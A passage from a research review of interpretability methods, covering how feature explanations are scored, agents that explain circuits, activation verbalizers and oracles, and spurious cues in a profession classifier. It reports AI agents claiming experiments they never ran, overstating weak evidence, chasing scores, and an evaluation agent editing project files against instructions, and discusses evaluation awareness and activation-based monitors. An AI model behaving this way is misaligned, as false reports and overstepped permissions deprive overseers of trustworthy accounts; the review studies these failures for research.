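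The embedding scores also suggest that the scorer was the problem, since the experts were only 1.6 points behind Delphi on that test. Nearly all of their deficit came from detection and fuzzing, in which Haiku had to apply each explanation as a rule. A stronger scorer might have handled the qualifications better. But an explanation can score well on the embedding test with some details wrong, so the test can't show that the experts got them right.

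Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. They found that the strongest activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. They also sorted the features by how much of their activation falls on a single token. The best score from any method averaged 91.6% for the five most concentrated features and 76.7% for the five least concentrated.

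Messy features could explain why all the methods did worse on some features, but not why the experts did worse than Delphi on the same ones. The experts were furthest behind Delphi, by 19.5 points, on the most concentrated features, which should be the easiest to describe.

The experts may still have been wrong about some features. They explained feature 7 as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A scorer guessing at random would be right about half the time, so scores this low suggest that the explanation fitted the non-activating examples better than the activating ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that it was accurate when tested by hand, but they also set the criteria they used to judge the human explanations better.

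The best-supported reason for the gap is that the scorer handles detail poorly. An agent that found the same details as the experts would probably have lost points for reporting them.

### Two agents with better results

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report a clearer advantage for agents. Their agent starts with a one-shot explanation, revises it up to four times, and ranks all the versions on seven measures. A revised version ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

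These percentages are less impressive than they look. With four revisions and one original, a revision would rank first 80% of the time even if all five versions were equally good. Claude's 83% is 50 features out of 60, compared with 48 expected by chance. GPT-4o mini's revisions did worse than chance. If the agent often stopped early, the chance figure would be lower. A fairer test would compare only the original and the final version.

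Some revisions were clearly worthwhile. For example, the one-shot explanation of one feature was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responds to informal French, which a reader could not have guessed from the original explanation.

Agents also behave differently when they are scored on different things. The agent in *From Input to Output* gets separate scores for describing a feature's input and its effect on the output. Its input score is high only if prompts that fit the explanation activate the feature and prompts just outside the explanation's scope don't. On 100 features, it had an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a simpler method that doesn't revise its descriptions.

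So agents will run interventions if these count toward their score. But this agent could revise its explanations for up to ten rounds using the same measures the researchers later used to compare it with other methods. Some of its lead could come from the kind of score-chasing Parkhamchuk and Payne describe.

### Six circuits with published answers

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on circuits that researchers had already explained, instead of using detection and fuzzing. In two of the six tasks, different models had to work out who receives a drink. The others involved choosing a later year, completing an acronym, recalling the colour of an object, and tracking which object is in which box. They compared the agent with a system, also built on Claude Opus 4.1, that received a fixed set of experimental results and explained each component in one pass.

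GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent and the one-shot system did about equally well. Both often agreed with the experts, but not consistently.

This test is coarse because each circuit has only two to seven published descriptions. In the task about years, one group of components finds the starting year and the other makes later years more likely. Even the explanation "attends to the year" would probably match the right group, and more detail would not improve the score.

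The agent did look for such detail. In the task about the drink, one component copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent tried other verbs and other kinds of participants, and reported that the component works for human names but not for companies. If this is right, the agent learned something beyond the component's published description, but the matching test couldn't reward it. (The agent also wrote that this specialization "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.)

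The published descriptions can be wrong or incomplete too. Researchers had labelled one component of Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary passages and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this could lose points for disagreeing with the label.

### Remembered and guessed answers

The agent may also reach a correct answer without relying much on its experiments. Claude could already recall the published circuit for the task about the drink and guess much of the one for tracking boxes. This prior knowledge was hard to detect from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognising the circuit, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes.

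A correct guess tells us nothing about whether the experiments worked, because the agent would have written the same thing whatever they showed. Suppose the agent reports that a component looks up what is in a box. How much this should change our minds depends on a ratio:

odds after the report = odds before × P(agent reports this if it is true) / P(agent reports this if it is false)

Suppose we start with even odds. If the agent makes this report for 90% of the components that look up the contents and 10% of those that don't, the ratio is 9 and the odds become 9 to 1. But an agent that guesses from the task might make it for 90% of both groups. The ratio is then 1 and the odds stay even, although the report is correct whenever the component does look up the contents. We can check for this by giving the same agent the task without any tools and comparing its answers with and without them.

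Haklay and colleagues tried a different check, which was to corrupt the experimental results. They mixed each result with a shuffled version of itself, using a noise level α between 0 and 1:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If the agent relied entirely on memory, noise should make little difference. In the drink task, accuracy fell substantially for both systems, but only when α was above 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain their answers.

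The reason accuracy held up at lower noise levels is less clear. The agent may have relied on memory, but the results may also have remained readable despite the noise. Suppose a component favours "Mary" with probability 0.9, and shuffling moves this 0.9 to "store". At noise level 0.7, the agent sees about 0.27 for "Mary" and 0.63 for "store", which is misleading for a single prompt. Over ten prompts, however, the shuffled values would fall on different words while the correct name always got about 0.27, so a careful agent could still find the pattern.

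The drop at high noise doesn't rule out memory either, because an agent that remembers the right answer might abandon it when the results seem to contradict it.

### Testing explanations by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answers. It applies to attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. One part of a head determines which tokens it reads from, and another determines what it copies. If two heads do the same job, swapping these parts between them should hardly change the model's predictions. The distance between two heads is therefore

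distance = ½ × (change from swapping the reading parts + change from swapping the copying parts)

Each system sorts the heads into groups that supposedly share a function. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means that the head is in the right group, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. These are the averages for five of the tasks:

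| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the drink (GPT-2 small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Who gets the drink (Pythia 160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems grouped the heads better than chance but usually worse than the experts. The agent did better than the one-shot system on two tasks and slightly worse on three, so running experiments again made no consistent difference.

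This measure can't detect trivial explanations because it ignores the content of the explanations. A system could name its groups "A" and "B" and get the same score. It also doesn't solve the problem of memorization, since a model that has memorized the published groups will score as well as the experts. But researchers can use it on circuits that nobody has explained yet, where there are no published groups to memorize.

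### Circuits that are harder to remember

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of memory by using 84 circuits in small networks that researchers had trained to follow known programs. They left out the well-known task about the drink. Their agent observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent starts again. Finally, it gives each component one of five general roles and describes what the component does.

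The agent chose the right role for 67–79% of components when run with each of four models, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Its descriptions were much weaker, with average scores between 0.25 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means partially correct.

One of the programs shows why this difference matters. It calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". One component marks each "x" and another combines the marks into a fraction. Calling the second component an "aggregator" is correct, but the same label fits 31 other components in the benchmark and leaves out what this one aggregates. The agents were better at finding this kind of broad truth than at supplying the details. (The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Khan and colleagues always used the lower of two judges' scores for the descriptions.)

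The best model also described the overall task correctly for 83% of circuits. But the agent had examples of each network's inputs and outputs, so it may have worked out many of the tasks from those alone. Testing the agent without access to the circuit would show how much the experiments added.

The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often at testing those hypotheses, because they planned incompletely, wrote code that didn't run or left hypotheses unresolved. GPT-5.4 produced the soundest plans, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

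### Reported experiments and real ones

An agent may report experiments it never ran. Chenhao Tan's talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives several examples. Some agents claimed to have done ablations (removing a component to see what changes), but their code contained none. Others claimed to have confirmed a cause with checks that couldn't establish one. In one case, the "validation" of a circuit only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list.

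Chenhao Tan's group built MechEvalAgent to catch these problems. It reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings extend to new cases. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people. It found at least one problem with coherence, such as a conclusion without enough support, in 80% of the projects, and at least one problem with reproducibility in more than 90%. These rates are high partly because a project was counted if it failed one check in any of three runs. The human projects had similar problems.

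In the most relevant example, an agent was replicating the circuit for the task about the drink. A circuit responsible for the behaviour should, on its own, preserve most of the full model's preference for the correct name. In the agent's own test the figure was −4.2%, meaning that the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name, but the agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published result. In a more open-ended project, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit, even though removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

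MechEvalAgent makes mistakes too. It missed 20 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, though it found 51 that they had missed. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify passing the project, despite instructions not to edit them, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

Even when an agent runs the right experiment, it may misread the result. Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on 20 concepts, using close negatives such as English text about Portuguese. The best agents scored 92.9 out of 100 at choosing features that separate a concept from other text, close to the expert reference's 98.9. At finding features that steer the model toward the concept, they scored 31.5, well below the reference's 57.8.

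The agents' own tests had often revealed the problem. To find a feature for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature fired more strongly on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), but Claude submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that responds to clinical symptoms, and tested its candidate on a medical history that mentioned none. The feature fired at 70.25, so it was probably responding to the format of clinical documents. GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible and reported finding a feature for symptoms.

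## Do descriptions written from activations say more than the input text?

Descriptions written from activations often contain no more information than the input text. Earlier researchers used six sets of factual questions to test verbalizers, the language models that write these descriptions. On those questions, a model that read only the text matched or beat the best verbalizer on average. But some verbalizers have named secret words that appeared nowhere in the text. These cases are hard to tell apart because a verbalizer, like the agent that guessed a circuit from its task, can write a sensible answer without learning much from the network it describes.

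### How a verbalizer receives activations

Researchers give a verbalizer an activation by putting a placeholder in its prompt and either replacing the placeholder's vector with the activation or adding the activation to that vector. The verbalizer then continues the prompt as though the placeholder were a word.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing activations in words. The first, Patchscopes, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the subject model. For example, after the subject model reads "the United States", researchers take the activation at the last token, insert it into a prompt such as "The currency of X is", and check whether the copy writes "dollar".

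The second, from the LatentQA project, trains the verbalizer on questions with known answers and gives it the activations of every token in the text. For example, the subject model might be told to act like a pirate. The verbalizer gets the activations but not the instructions, and has to answer questions about how the model will behave.

Anthropic also trained activation oracles to answer yes/no questions, such as whether a text is positive, and to predict the words that came before or after the token an activation was taken from. The prediction task needs no human labels, so it can supply most of the training examples. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead write free-form descriptions and earn a reward if a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

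### Privileged information

Li and colleagues call information privileged if we can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. In the simplest case, privileged information is anything a reader could not learn from the prompt alone.

Suppose a prompt mentions Alice and the verbalizer generates the answer "She comes from Norway." If the prompt gives her country, the verbalizer has only repeated the input. If the subject model learned about Alice in training and her country is present in its activations, the answer is privileged. But the verbalizer may also have inferred the country from her name, in which case the answer reflects the verbalizer's training rather than the subject model's.

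Researchers usually have the input already, so a description that repeats it is trivially true for them. A description that reflects the verbalizer's own knowledge is worse, because it can be wrong about the network even when it is correct about the world.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues tested whether six common sets of questions require privileged information at all. Each question asks for a fact about something in the text, such as a country's currency or the company that makes a product. For the baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, without any activations. They also trained a separate model to recover the text from the activations, and had an ordinary copy answer from the recovered text. These are the shares of correct answers with Llama 3.1 8B:

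| Question | Patchscopes | LatentQA training | Text only | Recovered text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
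| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With another model, Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline averaged 0.68, ahead of the LatentQA verbalizer at 0.61 and Patchscopes at 0.27.

The LatentQA verbalizer did significantly better than the baseline on the two questions about athletes. This could be a sign of privileged information, or it could be an effect of the scoring, which counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. LatentQA training teaches short answers, while an ordinary model may still be introducing its answer when the 20 tokens run out.

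The baseline shows that these questions are a poor test. The verbalizers may still have extracted privileged information from the activations, because a verbalizer that did would also write "dollar".

### Recovering the text from activations

The last column of the table is evidence that verbalizers might be getting their answers by text inversion, which means recovering the input text from activations and answering from that text. Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to recover the text. Given the activations of every token at one layer, it did so well enough that an ordinary model could answer as many questions from its output as from the original.

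So a verbalizer with access to all the activations has something close to the input text. Any training that rewards correct answers could teach it to reconstruct the text from them, even if nobody designed it to. The experiment shows that verbalizers could work this way, but not that they do.

A single activation contains less of the text. With a smaller recovery model, T5-Base, answers from the recovered text were correct 31% of the time on average, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes inserts the activation into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn, and counts as correct if any output contains the answer. When Li and colleagues limited it to reading from one layer and inserting into one, its average fell to about 10%, and the recovered text did better on five of the six sets of questions.

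### When the two models know different things

To separate the subject model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the subject model on biographies and interviews about them. These texts gave each person's country and favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game.

In one version, the facts were ones someone might guess from the names. The LatentQA verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time, although these people were new to it. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and its accuracy fell to 3%. On activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, both verbalizers' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so they seem to have based their answers on the names. In a third version, with made-up names and attributes, both verbalizers scored zero on every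 question.

Li and colleagues then reversed the setup, so that only the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, because the subject model's activations could not contain the answers, but the LatentQA verbalizer averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. In a similar test where both models had learned such facts, the averages were 24% and 35%. The tests are only roughly comparable, and each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so some guesses would have been right. Even so, there is no sign that the verbalizers did better when the subject model had learned the facts too.

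The verbalizers may not be the only cause of this. Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations directly, and it averaged only 25%, so the activations they used may have contained little information about the facts. A model can have learned a fact without representing it while processing a particular sentence, and then no verbalizer could report it from those activations.

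These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly short factual questions. They are strong evidence that a correct answer can come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, but weaker evidence about what larger verbalizers can read from activations.

### Vague answers and invented ones

Activation oracles can answer more open questions, such as why a model is about to change course in its reasoning. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli and colleagues tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. They asked the oracles 77 questions about activations from 33 pieces of reasoning on subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. A language model judge classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. Many could not be refuted because they fitted the general kind of problem and made no specific claim about the one at hand.

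When the researchers asked for specifics, the oracles often made them up. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, one answer correctly mentioned arrangements but then discussed the letters of "BANANA", which were unrelated to the problem.

Text inversion explained many of the apparent successes. In one experiment, the subject model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 and was about to reconsider. It had originally used an algebraic identity, and the oracle's answer named that method. The researchers then edited the reasoning so that the model checked the last digit instead, but kept the tokens the oracle read from identical. The oracle correctly changed its answer to digit checking. However, the phrase "units digit" came just before those tokens, so the oracle could have recovered the nearby words from the activations without detecting why the model was about to reconsider. Every correct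 update in this experiment repeated a keyword of this kind.

Jakkli and colleagues also designed three tasks on which text inversion can't help:

- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the subject model wrote any of it. It gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem was.
- The oracle had to recognise when a model had changed its answer to please a user, from reasoning that never mentioned the user. Its AUC was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.
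- The oracle had to notice that a puzzle lacked necessary information, from neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to". The same phrases also occurred in the reasoning about complete puzzles, and the oracle classified both cases the same way 53 times out of 54.

The last result has the same weakness as the test with made-up people. We don't know whether the activations on such a short, neutral phrase differ in a way that any method could read.

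Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, dispute the near-chance results on yes/no questions. They found that these oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, which hides what they can distinguish. On a task of detecting answers meant to please the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but it gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was right, and its AUC was 0.83. This correction is useful, but the bias toward "no" can't fully explain the earlier result. The 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues reported was already an AUC, so the two tests must differ in other ways.

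The number of activations matters too. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 from one activation and 2.10 from the last 50. The second score is still low, but it was higher than that of an ordinary Qwen3 model given the full text. This suggests that the oracle got something from the activations that the ordinary model did not get from the text.

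### Training oracles to be more specific

Bauer and colleagues blame part of the vagueness on the LatentQA training data. Many of its questions ask for details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain. When those details are missing, the oracle learns to guess or to give a safe, general answer.

Their replacement starts with reasoning the subject model wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits it in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's words but plausibly answerable from its activations. This discourages text inversion because copying nearby words no longer helps much.

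They also trained the oracle to predict nearby words in the subject model's own writing instead of in web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which the activations enter its prompt. On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, the new questions alone raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The score for avoiding vagueness improved clearly, from 0.076 to 0.205, but is still low on the scale.

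Hallucination increased at first. Bauer and colleagues think this is because the new questions taught the oracle to make more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. The score for avoiding hallucination then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as they added the other changes.

The gains may depend on details of the set-up. An abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* on the ICML website describes the gains as modest but significant and reports no substantial benefit from using activations from several layers, whereas the full paper does report one. Bauer and colleagues also warn that the judges are noisy and that some scores depend on the wording of the question.

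### How one setting can empty a description

The strength at which an activation is inserted into the prompt can alone make a description trivial. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) had Gemma 2B explain the features of its own SAE. They asked it for the meaning of the word "X", but replaced the vector for X with the feature's direction multiplied by a number they call the scale.

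At a low scale, the model gave contradictory explanations, presumably because the signal was too weak to detect. At a high scale, it gave explanations such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to ...", which is true of nearly any feature that responds to a word. The same feature in the same model could get a useful, false or empty explanation depending only on the scale.

The verbalizer defaults to a sentence that fits the prompt whatever the input is. This can't be text inversion, because the direction doesn't come from any particular text.

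Choosing the scale automatically is difficult because the obvious check fails. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal state was to the feature just before it answered. This similarity kept rising after the explanations had become generic, so picking the highest value would favour empty ones. They had more success by combining it with a measure of how uncertain the model was about its first word, which also rises at high scales:

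composite = α × similarity − (1 − α) × uncertainty

Combining the two measures put the best scale in the top three much more often than using either alone, but it can't fix every explanation. A feature that fires on words beginning with "Char" led to descriptions of charity and charm, and a reader would be unlikely to work out from these what the feature responds to.

### Rewarding a description for rebuilding the activation

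NLAs avoid the problem of choosing good questions by rewarding reconstruction instead. If h is the activation, scaled to a length of 1, and ĥ(z) is the second model's attempt to rebuild it from the description z, then

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

An empty description receives little reward because it doesn't help the second model reconstruct the activation. But the reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text so far. In early experiments without this step, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text that still improved the reconstruction.

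A verbalizer could also earn the reward by copying the input. NLAs sometimes quote sentences from it word for word. Descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, so they can't reproduce the many longer texts in full, but they could still summarise them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more useful for answering questions as training went on. They add that a model given the full input would probably do well on all of these questions, so they use the results only to compare NLAs with each other.

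Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measure whether a description goes beyond the general topic. They pair texts that share most of their words but differ on one question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" Another language model, the reader, answers this question about the first text from a description alone. It does so once with the description of that text and once with the description of the other text. The hard-negative separation is

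separation = ln [P(right answer with the matching description) / P(right answer with the other description)]

Descriptions that are true but too general produce a separation of 0. For example, if both descriptions say only that somebody lent a book, the reader gives each answer a probability of 0.5. If the matching description instead raises the probability of "Alice" to 0.9 and the other lowers it to 0.1, the separation is ln 9, or about 2.2.

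Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models. The separation began at 0.6–1.1 and reached 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates. Most of this increase came from the other description becoming more misleading. The benefit of the matching description over no description rose only from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49. This is partly because, with two possible answers, the benefit can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), while the harm from a misleading description has no limit. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the two descriptions are equally specific, but the benefit is 0.59 and the harm is 1.61.

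The descriptions did become more specific, but this test measures vagueness, not privileged information, since anyone who reads the original sentence knows who lent the book.

### More specific and more often wrong

The descriptions also made more unsupported claims over the same training. Lek and colleagues had a language model split each description into claims and check them against the source text. By the end of training, 78–84% of the claims were either absent from the text or contradicted by it. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the share was 76–93%.

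In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was correct that a real name was coming, but the names it contained were wrong: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

The reward helps to explain such errors, because a wrong name of the right kind can still move the reconstruction closer to the true activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence for this when they deleted individual claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text damaged it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The verbalizer can therefore be rewarded for including a false but related claim, which a reader may take as fact.

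Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased. The two studies used different models and judges, and Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. This stricter rule could penalize a privileged description. If an NLA wrote that a user was Russian because the model had inferred this internally, the judge could mark the claim as unsupported. Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation and predictions of later text, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

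They then changed the reward, because the original one can't detect some kinds of information. For any description, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that the description fits. Suppose that there are only four activations, pointing right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But right and left average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the error is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer has halved the possibilities and earns nothing for it.

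Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the second model a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has it remove the noise. If the copy lies about halfway between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter, and the description earns a reward. These are the results for the two methods at the end of training:

| Model | Claims without support | Correct answers about the text | Writing faults per description |
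|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 79.7% → 80.3% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 84.2% → 83.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

(The first figure in each cell is for the original reward and the second for Flow-NLA.)

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful and made fewer unsupported claims, though most of their claims still had no support in the text. Its hard-negative separation was about the same for Apertus and slightly lower for the other two models. So a better reward can reduce unsupported claims without making descriptions much less specific.

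### Evidence of hidden knowledge

The best evidence for activation oracles comes from tests on models fine-tuned to have hidden knowledge or harmful behaviour. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They then gave the oracle the model's activations from the start of its reply and asked for the word. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tests. On the fourth, prompting the model could get it to reveal the secret, so the activations were not the only source of that information.

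The oracle probably didn't get the secret word through text inversion, because the word wasn't in the prompt and the model had not yet given a hint. The word probably wasn't stored in the oracle itself either, because researchers had trained it on the original model, which had no secret. This seems to conflict with the tests on made-up people, in which verbalizers' descriptions included almost no information that was stored only in the subject model. One possible explanation is that a model trained to hint at "moon" has that concept active whenever it plays the game. The oracle then only has to identify a familiar concept, while in the tests on made-up people the verbalizer had to recover an obscure fact that may not have been active at all.

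Jakkli and colleagues found something similar when they added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations. The model's text hardly changed, and a language model given only that text detected no difference, but the oracle did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the first apparent cue in the prompt, the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed that word to "champagne". This led them to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. The descriptions were informative because they gave the researchers a lead they could check without the NLA.

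The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behavior. In one experiment, instructions rewarded Claude for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers were penalized, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction.

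Another of their results is harder to interpret. Agents with an NLA could work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, even without the model's training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so the reason may already have been encoded in its weights. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to discover the problem, but it makes it less certain that the NLA read the reason from the activations, because shared knowledge caused the verbalizers' errors in the tests by Li and colleagues.

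The same caution applies to evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA descriptions contained signs of this in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 no such suspicion appeared in the model's own output. However, a person reading the transcripts might also have recognised many of them as tests. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed the same, but this could be because the text looked less like a test. Steering the model toward or away from the idea of being tested also changed the NLA descriptions, with the prompts unchanged. That is better evidence that the descriptions reflect the activations, though it doesn't show whether the model suspected a test before it was steered.

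### Themes, details and repeated answers

Verbalizers can avoid false claims by being vague, or give specifics by guessing. The same tradeoff affects advice on how to read their descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and they recommend reading descriptions for their themes. For example, an NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Reading for themes protects readers from such errors, but anyone who has the passage already knows that it is about Korean records. The details are more likely to be new to that reader, but they are also the least reliable part of the description.

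Repetition can help identify which details are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and accepted the answer only if at least eight responses agreed. This rule raised the share of answers that were right from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle then gave an accepted answer only 19.4% of the time. Out of 100 cases, the rule would reduce right answers from about 47 to 18 and wrong answers from about 53 to 1.

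Agreement is not enough, because a verbalizer can repeat the same guess. The oracle that kept predicting 10 and 12 for every arithmetic problem could have passed a consistency test. Jakkli and colleagues therefore recommend that every evaluation include tasks that text inversion can't solve, and a run in which the oracle gets no activations. On questions about topics that Chinese models censor, their oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, so the activations can't have been the source of what it revealed. A newer benchmark, CHIVE, compares predictions of a model's behaviour made with and without such tools.

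Developers already use verbalizers despite these problems, partly because reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

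## When has an obvious explanation hidden a spurious cue or a dataset bias?

There seem to be few documented cases of an obvious explanation hiding a spurious cue. The clearest comes from an artificial vision model whose cues the researchers had built in themselves. A spurious cue is a property that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but isn't what the model should rely on, such as green grass in pictures of cows. Other studies show only that models use such cues and that people or automated systems can find them.

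A trivial explanation usually only wastes the reader's time, but it can do harm if it hides a spurious cue. Suppose someone is checking a profession classifier for spurious cues and finds a feature labelled "nurse". They expected such a feature, so they move on. If the feature actually responds to women, they have missed a spurious cue.

### How two explanations can fit equally well

Suppose the classifier has to tell nurses from professors, and in its training biographies every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. The first two rows of this table show such data. The last two rows add biographies that break the pairing, on the assumption that the feature responds to gender:

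| Biographies | Number | Feature fires | Fits "nurse" | Fits "female" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Male professors | 50 | No | No | No |
| Male nurses | 50 | No | Yes | No |
| Female professors | 50 | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, "nurse" and "female" fit exactly the same biographies, so any score based on those rows must be the same for both. This includes F1, IoU and correlation, which were good at detecting over-general explanations. Close negatives don't help either, because those rows contain no male nurses. With all four rows included, "female" still has a precision and recall of 1, while both fall to 0.5 for "nurse".

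Real data usually contain some exceptions, but a few of them barely change the score. If there are equally many nurses and professors, and a share e of the nurses are men and the same share of the professors are women, then

balanced accuracy of "nurse" = 1 − e

With e = 0.02, the explanation "nurse" scores 0.98. Few people would worry about the missing 0.02, since most explanations score much lower. A random sample of 50 activating biographies would include no female professors 36% of the time, so the explainer may not be shown an exception.

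When the examples fit both explanations equally well, the explainer's choice between them depends on its prior. If the biographies often mention hospitals and patients, it will probably write "nurse". Asking for a more specific explanation wouldn't fix this, because "nurse in a hospital" could be wrong in the same way.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, created this situation with real biographies. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only male professors and female nurses. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. If we count "nurse" as a guess of "female", a classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender half the time. These are the results:

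| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

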